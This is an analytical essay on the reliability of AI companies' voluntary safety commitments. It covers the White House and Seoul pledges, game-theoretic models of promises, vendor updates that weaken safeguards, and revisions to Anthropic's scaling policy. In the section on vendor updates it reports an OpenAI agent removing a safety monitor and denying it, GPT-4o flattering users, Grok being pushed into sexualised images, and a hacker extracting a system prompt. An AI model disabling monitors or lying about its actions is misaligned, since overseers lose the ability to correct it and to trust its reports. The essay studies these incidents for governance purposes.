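# Can AI companies' safety commitments be relied on without outside verification or binding rules?

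## What makes a company's promise reliable

AI safety commitments are public promises by AI companies to do or not do specific things in order to prevent serious harm. A company may promise to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, protect it from theft, prohibit certain uses, or stop developing it if it cannot be made safe. Leading developers, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google and Meta, have made many such promises since 2023, often at the request of governments and mostly without legal backing. Usually the company itself writes the terms, judges whether it has kept them, and can change them. Whether others can rely on a promise depends on the company's motives, which outsiders can only guess at, and on the promise's terms, which they can read.

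### The texts of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 President Biden convened Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Their agreement, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments. The companies agreed to red-team their models (attack them on purpose to find failures), share information about risks, protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone who has them can use to run it), reward outsiders who report flaws, help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, study harms to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

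The eight commitments vary a good deal in precision. The companies promised to limit access to unreleased weights to "those whose job function requires it", which an auditor could check against the staff list and access logs. They also promised to "work toward information sharing" and to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", and it is hard to say what would violate either promise. The red-teaming commitment lists dangers to test for, including help with biological weapons and a model's capacity to copy itself, but sets no minimum amount of testing. None of the eight requires a company to hold back a model that does badly in testing.

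Commitments that mentioned particular models covered only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 given as examples of that frontier. It is unclear whether "current" means July 2023 or the day a new model is released. The first reading covers almost every later flagship model, while the second excludes any new model that is less powerful than the best one already available. The text also doesn't define how to measure overall power or specify who would judge it.

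Eight more companies joined that September, as the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records. Their version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, applied to models stronger than "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". This is stricter for a company behind its rivals, because any model that beats the company's own previous best now counts. But the September version also required signatories to attend to the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". Both versions were to last until regulation covered the same issues, and the Biden administration presented the July text as "only a first step" towards binding obligations.

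At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Zhipu.ai from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates, agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company would set thresholds beyond which a model's severe risks become intolerable. In the extreme, if it could not bring the risks back under those thresholds, it undertook "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The 2023 texts contain no such pause commitment, which is a promise to stop if the required safeguards are not in place.

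The other terms are less strict. Each company sets its own risk thresholds, with input from its government "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether the remaining risk falls below them. Its approach "may evolve in the future", as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. It may withhold information if publishing it would increase the risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. It must explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in judging whether it keeps its commitments, but it could meet that requirement by saying that they take no part.

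Not all supporters of the Seoul text thought it was sufficient. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) quotes Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcoming the promise to halt dangerous models and adding that it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, expected the commitments to speed up the creation of shared standards and help the public judge individual companies, which are real benefits that do not require enforcement by a court.

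The signatories also agreed that each would publish a safety framework, a policy stating which AI capabilities the company treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Under the Seoul plan, a framework covers how the company assesses risk before and during a model's use, where it sets its thresholds and why, which safeguards keep a model within them, what happens if the safeguards fall short, and who in the company is responsible. The core is usually a conditional commitment. For example, if a model can give a novice substantial help towards a biological weapon, the company will not release it without certain protections. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) treats this form as useful to various actors with different means of enforcement, so the same commitment could appear in a company's blog post, a contract or a statute. *Evaluating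 AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve developers' frameworks, notes that legislation now uses the frameworks as a point of reference.

Governments still seek voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump called "morally binding" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). The signatories accepted four layers of control: monitoring of the models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an external auditor, and an independent board committee (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The White House announced no means of enforcement (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In December the companies agreed to deadlines,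 the most concrete of which was to hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026. There is no deadline for the auditor to finish (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

### Four properties

Others can rely on a company's promise when it meets four conditions. Its terms are clear enough that two people looking at the same conduct would agree on whether it broke the promise. Outsiders can see that conduct. The company would lose more by breaking the promise than by keeping it. The company cannot freely rewrite the promise.

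A promise can have some of these properties and lack the rest. The rule on access to weights is clear, but outsiders can't see whether a company follows it. Anyone can see whether a company has published a report on a new model, but people will disagree about whether the report is adequate. The deadline for hiring an auditor is clear and outsiders can see whether it is met, but a company that misses it faces no stated penalty. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), which scored how far companies had carried out the 2023 promises, calls for clear definitions and public verification. Those changes would make promises clearer and compliance more visible, but they wouldn't change the consequences of breaking a promise.

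*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses "commitment" in the game-theoretic sense. An actor makes a commitment only by binding itself so that going back would be impossible or leave it significantly worse off, and the commitment is credible when others believe that the actor will follow through. AI companies and governments use the word for any public undertaking. By the stricter definition, much of the 2023 text contains no commitments. The text can still have value, but not because it calls its undertakings commitments.

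### Cheap talk

When a company announces that its new model is safe and nobody outside can check, economists call the message cheap talk, because the listener cannot verify it and the speaker faces no direct penalty for lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this with verifiable disclosure, where a speaker may stay silent but cannot lie. Sobel and Crawford introduced the original model of cheap talk in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, an informed sender sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. They showed that in equilibrium the sender divides the range of possible facts into bands and reveals only which band the truth lies in. The message can convey more when the two parties' interests are closer. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* explains that full honesty is possible when their interests coincide, and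 that the message conveys nothing when their interests are directly opposed.

An invented example shows why the bands appear. A model's risk lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the company knows it. A regulator wants restrictions exactly as strict as the risk, while the company wants them lighter by 0.1. If the regulator believed precise numbers, the company would understate every one, so the regulator can't believe them. The regulator can believe a coarser message, "low" for risks under 0.7 and "high" for the rest. It sets restrictions at the middle of the reported band, which is 0.35 for "low" and 0.85 for "high". A company whose risk is exactly 0.7 would like restrictions of 0.6, which is equally far from both, so companies with lower risk prefer to say "low", companies with higher risk prefer to say "high", and none gains by lying. If the company instead wants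 restrictions lighter by 0.25, the dividing line moves up to 1, every company says "low", and the regulator learns nothing.

AI companies' interests partly overlap with the public's. A developer has its own reasons to fear a catastrophe caused by its AI, so it has some reason to be truthful about a large danger. Its interests differ from the public's on how many months of delay a small danger justifies, and most actual decisions are likely to be of that kind. The sender-receiver model also fits promises imperfectly, because it concerns facts the sender already knows. A company making a promise has private knowledge of how much it intends to sacrifice to keep it, but it may be wrong about that.

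### Time inconsistency

A company can make a promise sincerely and still break it. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) examines how a government's best plan today can stop being its best choice later, a problem now known as time inconsistency. Its simplest example is a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody build. The government announces that it will not put up dams or levees there. People would stay away if they believed this, but they can see that protecting the houses will be the sensible choice once they are built. So they build, and the army engineers then put up the levees.

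Kydland and Prescott define a policy as consistent if, in every period, it is the best choice given what people have already done and given that later choices will follow the same rule. Such a policy can still be worse than the best plan made at the outset. In their two-period version, the policymaker who chooses in the second period treats first-period decisions as settled, and so ignores how expectations of the second-period choice affected them. The best initial plan takes that effect into account. They say the failure is "not due to myopia", since the policymaker may weigh the entire future correctly. It occurs because no mechanism makes the later policymaker honour the expectations on which others acted.

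A company can face the same problem as the government. Suppose it promises to pause if its models cross a threshold. It benefits right away, as cautious researchers join, customers sign contracts and legislators turn to other matters. Two years later, a model crosses the threshold. The company already has the researchers and the contracts, so keeping the promise would now only set it back. Leaders who choose the best course from then on may drop the promise, even if they meant it when they made it. Regulators who foresee this will discount the promise from the start. A sincere company therefore has a reason to want to be bound by its promise, because otherwise it can't get the trust its sincerity deserves.

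The Seoul signatories reserved the right to change their approach because the science was changing, and a company that had bound itself to a particular test in 2024 might now be running a useless one. But a rule need not be rigid, because, as Kydland and Prescott note, a plan can make its decisions depend on what people later observe. A company could state in advance what evidence would justify a weaker safeguard, or let someone else decide whether that evidence has arrived, rather than keep the right to decide afresh when its promise becomes burdensome.

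### Keep, break or amend: an invented example

In a hypothetical case, a company that promised a safeguard is now due to provide it. It has three options and will choose the cheapest. Keeping the promise costs G, which includes sales lost to delay. Breaking it costs p(L + R) on average, where p is the chance that someone establishes the breach, L is the legal penalty and R is the reputational loss. Amending the promise before acting, so that the company doesn't violate it, costs A, which covers notice, explanation and bad press.

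Suppose G is $500m, p is 0.2, L is $1m, R is $300m and A is $40m. Breaking the promise then costs 0.2 × $301m, or $60.2m. Amending it costs $40m, and keeping it costs $500m. The table shows what happens as the conditions change, with amounts in millions of dollars.

| Conditions | Keep: G | Break: p(L + R) | Amend: A | Cheapest course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 500 | 60.2 | 40 | Amend |
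| p = 0.9 | 500 | 270.9 | 40 | Amend |
| L = $1bn | 500 | 260 | 40 | Amend |
| p = 0.9 and L = $1bn | 500 | 1,170 | 40 | Amend |
| A = $600m, the rest as at the start | 500 | 60.2 | 600 | Break |
| p = 0.9, L = $1bn and A = $600m | 500 | 1,170 | 600 | Keep |

Near-certain detection and a billion-dollar penalty make breach by far the worst option, but the company still does not keep its promise, because it can rewrite the promise for $40m. If A is instead raised to $600m and everything else stays as it was at the start, the company breaks the promise quietly. If amendment is restricted and detection improves but the penalty does not increase, a breach costs $270.9m, little more than half of G. Increasing the penalty without improving detection is about as ineffective. In this example, the company keeps its promise only when amendment is restricted, detection improves and the penalty increases.

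Clarity affects p, the chance that someone *establishes* a breach rather than merely suspects one. If the terms are vague, p may be low even with full access to the company's records. Vagueness also lowers G, since almost any effort will count as working toward information sharing. A company can therefore have an excellent record of keeping its promises because they demanded little.

The example is crude because it supposes a single decision and leaders who care only about the average loss. It also ignores a difference between A and R. Companies normally amend commitments in public, so a company that amends is certain to incur A, but a company that breaches incurs R only if someone proves the breach. Critics who punish every open revision but cannot detect breaches may therefore push a company away from amending its commitments and towards breaching them.

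### When a promise needs no enforcement

Some promises are in a company's own interest to keep. If G were $20m in the starting case, the company would provide the safeguard because both alternatives would cost more. The 2023 text probably includes some promises of this kind. The companies described red-teaming as essential to successful products, and they could meet the promise on reporting flaws by adding AI systems to their existing bounty schemes. A promise that costs little can still be useful, because rivals and customers learn what to expect and the company's own staff can cite it.

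The other case is a company whose leaders value safety enough to bear a large G. If they would give up $470m to have the safeguard in place, keeping the promise costs them $30m on balance, less than the $40m for amending it. Some leaders may not do this calculation and may just regard their word as binding. The economics doesn't rule out such leaders, and a policy that assumed they didn't exist would waste their goodwill. But they are hard to identify, because in the years before a promise becomes expensive, leaders who would pay to keep it and leaders who would not can publish identical frameworks.

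G can also change over time, rising as rivals retreat from their commitments. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes how one laboratory's weaker standards give the others a market incentive to follow. By July 2026, a third-party review had found leading companies quietly backing away from some safety protocols, according to Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). A company may need no enforcement to keep a promise at first, but a good deal of it once a rival releases a stronger model without the safeguard.

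## How an update can change a safeguard built into a vendor's system

A company may drop a safeguard under pressure from competitors, but it can also lose one by accident. Most people and businesses use AI models that run on the vendor's computers. The vendor can change the model at any time, customers get the change without installing anything, and the product usually keeps its name. Within a year of launching GPT-4o in ChatGPT, OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). A safeguard that a customer tests in March may therefore work differently in April, even if the company's written promises haven't changed.

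### The layers

A vendor can build a safeguard into any of several layers. The trained weights give the model its habits, such as refusing to explain how to make a bomb. A written specification describes how the company wants the model to behave. The vendor's system prompt gives the model instructions at the start of each conversation. Filters check the model's inputs and outputs and block some of them. Usage policies and account rules determine what customers may do and which features they can use. Monitoring is meant to catch misuse and malfunctions while the product runs. The table shows who usually controls each layer and how much of a change a customer can see.

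| Layer | Who can change it | When a change takes effect | Notice to users | What users can observe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | Teams that train models and approve launches | After training and testing; the release itself may take a day or two | Release notes, often brief | Only the model's answers |
| Written specification | At OpenAI, any employee can propose a change and a group from several departments approves it | When the company trains a model on the new text | Public change log at OpenAI | The full text, if the company publishes it |
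| System prompt | Engineers, normally after a colleague's review | Within minutes or hours | A change log at a few companies, none at most | The text at a few companies, elsewhere only the answers |
| Input and output filters | Product and safety staff | Within minutes or hours | Usually none, or a general release note | Which requests the product blocks |
| Usage policies and account rules | Legal, policy and product staff | On a date the company chooses | Whatever the company's terms provide | The published rules, and any loss of access |
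| Monitoring settings | Security and safety staff | Within minutes or hours | Usually none | Almost nothing |

The specification is the easiest technical layer for outsiders to read, but it has the least direct effect on a model's answers. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's specification, the Model Spec, as a target that is usually up to three months ahead of what its models do. The Spec covers the model but not the memory features, monitoring and policy enforcement around it. Editing the Spec changes no answers until OpenAI trains a model on the new text. A new filter or system prompt affects answers as soon as it goes live, and most customers can detect the change only from those answers.

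The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that two of eight developers, Anthropic and xAI (which makes the chatbot Grok), published the system prompts of their leading models. The other six were OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. Anthropic's log covers the Claude website and mobile apps but not the API, the interface through which other businesses build Claude into their own software. xAI's published prompts include text that it inserts ahead of other businesses' prompts when they use Grok through its API, so those businesses rely partly on instructions they didn't write.

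OpenAI commits in its Model Spec to never use system messages to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity in its own products, including ChatGPT. That commitment is fairly clear, but in November 2025 OpenAI was not publishing the messages, so outsiders had no text to check. The commitment also doesn't cover accidents or products that other companies build on OpenAI's models.

There is less evidence about filters, because vendors seldom describe them. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026), a blog post that collects users' complaints, describes an update to Google's Gemini app in late August 2026. Users reported that the app had begun to refuse harmless fiction and even a question about converting a document to another format. The release notes mentioned only "the latest advances from our models". These complaints can't establish what Google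 changed, and anyone who relies on a vendor's filter has the same difficulty finding out.

Account rules can give the same model different safeguards in different products. In January 2026, after users had made Grok produce images of undressed women and children, xAI restricted image generation on the social network X to paying subscribers. Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports that people could still generate images in the separate Grok app without subscribing. Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026) reports that after X announced further limits, nine Reuters reporters tested them with dozens of prompts and still obtained sexualised images of people who had not consented.

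Monitoring is the safeguard customers can observe least, because a product looks the same whether its monitor is on or off. Staff can switch a monitor off, and AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, may be able to as well. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026).

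### GPT-4o, from decision to screen

OpenAI published an unusually detailed account of its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI had not changed the Model Spec's rule against sycophancy.

OpenAI began by setting a goal for the update, which was for the model to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. A company can deliberately drop a promised behaviour at this stage by choosing a goal that conflicts with it, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it wanted the model to flatter users more.

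To train an update, OpenAI takes a base model, trains it on examples of ideal answers, and then applies reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

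As an example with invented numbers, suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 10 points and a flattering one 6, while user feedback gives them 4 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the candid answer scores higher, by 8.8 to 6.6. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.5 to 7. A safeguard can therefore disappear as a side effect of training for something else, even though nobody has removed the reward for candour.

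OpenAI then combined adjustments that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. The company's early assessment was that they did harm in combination. Before release, its automated evaluations had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version had liked it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some expert testers did feel that the model was slightly off.

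OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because of a few people's impressions. It released the update, and later called this "the wrong call". The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI didn't announce the update, because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it later admitted that it had said too little in its release notes. By Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

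Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals differed so clearly from the ones the company wanted. It is less clear whether OpenAI broke a commitment. The company presents its Model Spec as a description of intended behaviour and doesn't claim that its models always comply, so a model can violate the Spec without OpenAI breaking a promise.

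According to the same *Fortune* article, one outsider, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator, claimed to have tricked GPT-4o into revealing its system prompt before and after the rollback, and looked for differences that might explain the flattery. But OpenAI had edited the prompt as an emergency repair. Without a dated log of changes, he couldn't easily tell whether a difference between the two versions had contributed to the flattery or was part of the repair.

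OpenAI responded by promising to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when the metrics looked good, to test for sycophancy before release, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. These promises fill gaps in the process it described, but OpenAI still decided whether a problem was bad enough to block a launch.

### Changes to Grok's instructions

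xAI's troubles in 2025 mostly came from the system prompt. Lucas Hansen, cofounder of the AI education nonprofit CivAI, explained in Fortune (2025) that a new prompt can alter a model's behaviour quickly, without a full update. That also means that a single employee may be able to do it.

In February 2025 Grok briefly censored some sources, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone altered the prompt of the Grok account that answers posts on X. Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about unrelated matters. xAI said in a statement, reprinted by VentureBeat, that the change violated its policies and that whoever made it had bypassed the normal code review. The company did not name the person. It promised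 to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub so that the public could review every change, to stop staff editing the prompt without review, and to set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

The next failure was apparently an accident. Late on 7 July, xAI updated some of the code that feeds instructions to Grok on X, which brought back instructions the company had retired. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces xAI's explanation. One of the retired lines told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others told it to be engaging and to match the tone of the post it was answering. Grok produced antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. Engineers then removed instructions experimentally to find which ones had caused the replies.

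By then xAI had been publishing its prompts for nearly two months. But Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI models, pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about political correctness did not appear anywhere in the published history. He attributed this to xAI updating the public record by hand, and suggested that the record should update automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. xAI appeared to have broken its promise to let the public review every change, though the omission may have been as accidental as the update itself.

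### OpenAI's 2026 rewrite of the Model Spec

GPT-4o's behaviour had changed without a change to the Model Spec, but on 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec itself around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models that take more consequential actions need to exercise judgement in situations their instructions don't address. The division of authority stayed much the same. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work subject to both.

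OpenAI's update to its Model Spec strengthened some safeguards. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that a new section on human oversight instructs the model to remain correctable, to make errors and risks visible, and not to evade monitoring, correction or shutdown. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions and found that OpenAI's red lines, its most basic limits, had not changed.

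The Spec gives each rule a level of authority, and neither developers nor users can override a root-level rule. Mowshowitz also found that OpenAI had moved one rule from root level to user level, where a user can explicitly override it. This rule says that the model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions. Mowshowitz consulted the AI model Opus, which answered that the move made no practical difference, given what users could already do, but Mowshowitz still regretted it. OpenAI added a root-level rule that the model must treat side effects as real unless told otherwise, even when a task looks like a test. It is hard to say whether an agent following the new text would be more careful or less.

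OpenAI described many of its deletions as retiring style guidance. These deletions included the separate sections telling the model to love humanity and to be curious, but Mowshowitz objected that loving humanity isn't a matter of style. A change log can record every edit and still describe some of them in a way that readers dispute. Readers could check OpenAI's description because the old and new texts are both public. OpenAI's change log records the demotion of the side-effects rule in a single line.

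OpenAI argues that published rules "constrain change by requiring any change to be explicit". That is true of changes to the text, but not necessarily of changes to the models. When OpenAI released the new Spec, it acknowledged that its models "do not yet fully reflect" it. A reader at the time could learn from the Spec how OpenAI wanted its models to behave, but not how closely a particular model followed it.

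OpenAI does measure how well its models follow its Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of test scenarios covering as many of the Spec's statements as possible, and OpenAI reported that newer models comply better than older ones. A small part of that improvement is due to scoring older models against rules written after their training. OpenAI released the tests, so outsiders can run them too. But the tests have only a few examples per rule, so they won't reveal much about rare situations, where a safeguard may matter most.

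### Depending on one vendor

The vendor of a hosted model may replace or retire the version a business has built on, and moving to another vendor is expensive. Suppose a pharmacy chain spends four months confirming that its assistant never recommends a dose, and the vendor then gives 60 days' notice that it will retire the model. The chain can move to the vendor's new model with its testing half finished, or to a rival's model, which would also require rewriting its prompts, rebuilding its software connections and negotiating a new contract. It will probably stay, and the vendor knows this. Because switching is difficult, a vendor that weakens a safeguard loses less business than it otherwise would.

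Version pinning is a partial remedy. The customer requests a specific, dated version of a model instead of the latest one, and the vendor keeps that version's weights unchanged until retiring it. Pinning would protect a customer from a retraining like GPT-4o's, but it doesn't necessarily keep the system prompt, the filters or the software that runs the model the same. Two episodes at Anthropic show how much these parts matter.

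In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained for six weeks of worse results, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Anthropic found three causes. In March it had reduced how much the model reasoned by default before answering, because some users faced long delays, according to The Decoder. A change meant to save computation discarded some of the model's earlier reasoning. On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt asking for shorter answers, which, combined with other prompt changes, made the model's code worse. It removed the line four days later. The model's weights had not changed, so checking its version would not have revealed the problem. Businesses using the API were not affected, because all three changes were in products built around the model, as Anthropic's *An update on recent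 Claude Code quality reports* (2026) explains.

API customers fared worse in August and September 2025, when bugs in Anthropic's serving software degraded several named versions of Claude. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes one bug that sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, then 16% in the worst hour after a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests among servers. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that would have revealed it. The first bug appeared on 5 August. Anthropic reported on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), on 12 September that it had identified the root causes, and it had published the postmortem by 17 September.

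Neither episode involved a safeguard, as far as Anthropic's accounts show. But even though programmers notice bad code within hours and complain, Anthropic needed weeks to find the causes. A safeguard against helping with biological weapons might apply in only a tiny fraction of conversations, and the people it obstructs would not report that it had stopped working.

Vendors can only log or give notice of changes they know about. xAI didn't know that it had brought back old instructions, and OpenAI didn't know that it had trained its model to flatter. A log also shows what changed but not the effect, so a line asking for shorter answers looks harmless even if it does harm. Notice of a planned model retirement is more useful because it gives customers time to run their own tests, provided they can finish before the deadline.

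A customer that downloads a model's weights can keep running the same model for as long as it likes, even after the vendor retires it. The customer can use its own prompt and filters, and no vendor can alter its copy. But the customer also takes over the vendor's work, including monitoring, and the risk of bugs in the serving software. Anyone else who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards. If someone discovers a dangerous flaw, the vendor can publish a better version but can't recall the old one.

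### The case for fast updates

Vendors have a good reason to resist rules that would slow updates, because updates also repair safeguards. OpenAI reduced the harm from GPT-4o within three days of completing the release. If it had had to give customers 30 days' notice of every change, the sycophantic model would have stayed in ChatGPT until late May. Pinning a version also delays repairs. Retiring an old model can be a safety measure, because customers who stay on it keep its known weaknesses, and people who have learned to get round its refusals can go on doing so.

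Repairs can go wrong too. One of Anthropic's bugs in 2025 surfaced after engineers fixed what they believed was the underlying fault and removed an earlier workaround that had been hiding a deeper one. OpenAI took a full day over its rollback partly to avoid creating new problems. Restoring a version that has already been in use is generally safer than rushing out a new fix, and a notice rule could allow it at any time.

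A rule could also require advance notice of ordinary changes but let vendors make urgent repairs immediately and explain them afterwards. The vendor would decide what counts as urgent and might define it too broadly, but a prompt public explanation would let others judge whether the repair was urgent, and need not slow it. In July 2025 xAI found that its new model, Grok 4, was searching the internet for Elon Musk's opinions when users asked for its own. The company changed the system prompt and posted the new wording on GitHub, so Willison (2025) could point readers to the exact line it had added. OpenAI had spent weeks preparing its April update, but users learned what was in it only after it had failed.

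## How companies rewrite their safety policies

A safeguard can weaken while a company's written policy stays the same, as happened with GPT-4o. A company can also rewrite its policy so that dropping a safeguard doesn't breach it. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has an unusually full public record of revisions. Anthropic published the first version in September 2023 and eight more by July 2026, five of them in 2026. Version 3.4, from July, was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December 2026.

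### From version 1.0 to version 3.4

Anthropic (2023) built version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), a series of increasingly strict safeguards modelled on the US biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Its models at the time were classed as ASL-2. A model would need ASL-3 safeguards if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate itself. Anthropic would test for these abilities each time a model's effective compute (a measure that counts better training methods as well as more computing power) grew fourfold. If a test found them and the next level's safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training. It committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its models became too capable for the safeguards it had in place, and to manage its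 finances so it could afford a pause.

The table compares that text with two later stages.

| | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Versions 3.0 to 3.4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause training or delay release whenever the required safeguards are missing | Use interim measures first; pause training of equally capable models until the security standard is in place | Delay only if Anthropic is clearly ahead, or if all close rivals have strong safety measures |
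| Rivals | Their dangerous models are no excuse; substantial loosening only in an extreme emergency | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones | Rivals' position and conduct decide whether a duty to delay exists |
| Security | At ASL-3, non-state attackers are unlikely to steal the weights, and states can do so only at significant expense | ASL-3 excludes states that target Anthropic specifically and insiders with access to the weights; higher thresholds require protection against states | Anthropic keeps its ASL-3 protections; protection against states becomes a recommendation to the industry |
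| Amendment | The board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust; Anthropic publishes changes before they take effect | The same, on a proposal from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The same, but Anthropic may publish a change on the day it takes effect |

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside its management, to look after the company's public mission. The Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee in charge of carrying out the policy.

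The treatment of rivals changed most. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not make its own acceptable, because arguing otherwise leads to a race to the bottom. It could imagine loosening its restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, for instance if a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe with AI. But it would consult governments first and publish its case as far as possible.

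By May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, or was about to, since Anthropic's models would then add little to the total risk. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall danger and invest in persuading the US government to regulate. Otherwise, pausing was still the default.

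### Version 3.0

In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to hold its models' risk to an acceptable level whatever other developers did, and with it the general pause commitment. It replaced these with a list of what it plans to do regardless of its rivals and a list of what it thinks every leading developer should do. Anthropic writes of the measures on the second list that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

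Anthropic's plans for its own models are similar to its recommendations for the industry on the lesser dangers, but differ widely on the greatest one. For models that could help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon, Anthropic promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections and expects to meet its own recommendation. For models that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even users backed by leading states can't cause a catastrophe with the model or its stolen weights. It also recommends that developers show that insiders, including the chief executive, can't bypass the controls. Anthropic's own plan for such models consists of research into new kinds of security, comprehensive logging of AI development, better tests and published reports. A company could complete all of this work without meeting the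 recommendation.

The policy still commits Anthropic to delay in some cases, which an appendix on competitors sets out. These involve "highly capable" models, the policy's term for those that cross the AI research threshold. If Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own safety measures match theirs. It will also make a significant effort to adopt a competitor's better safeguard where the cost is comparable, but it won't necessarily delay to do so.

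Suppose that Anthropic has three close rivals, two of them careful and one reckless. Neither duty to delay applies, because Anthropic isn't clearly ahead and not every rival has strong safety measures. The duties also don't apply when Anthropic can't tell which scenario it is in, since both depend on clear or strong evidence, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell. Under version 2.2, by contrast, uncertainty about a model's abilities required more caution. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was safely below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it.

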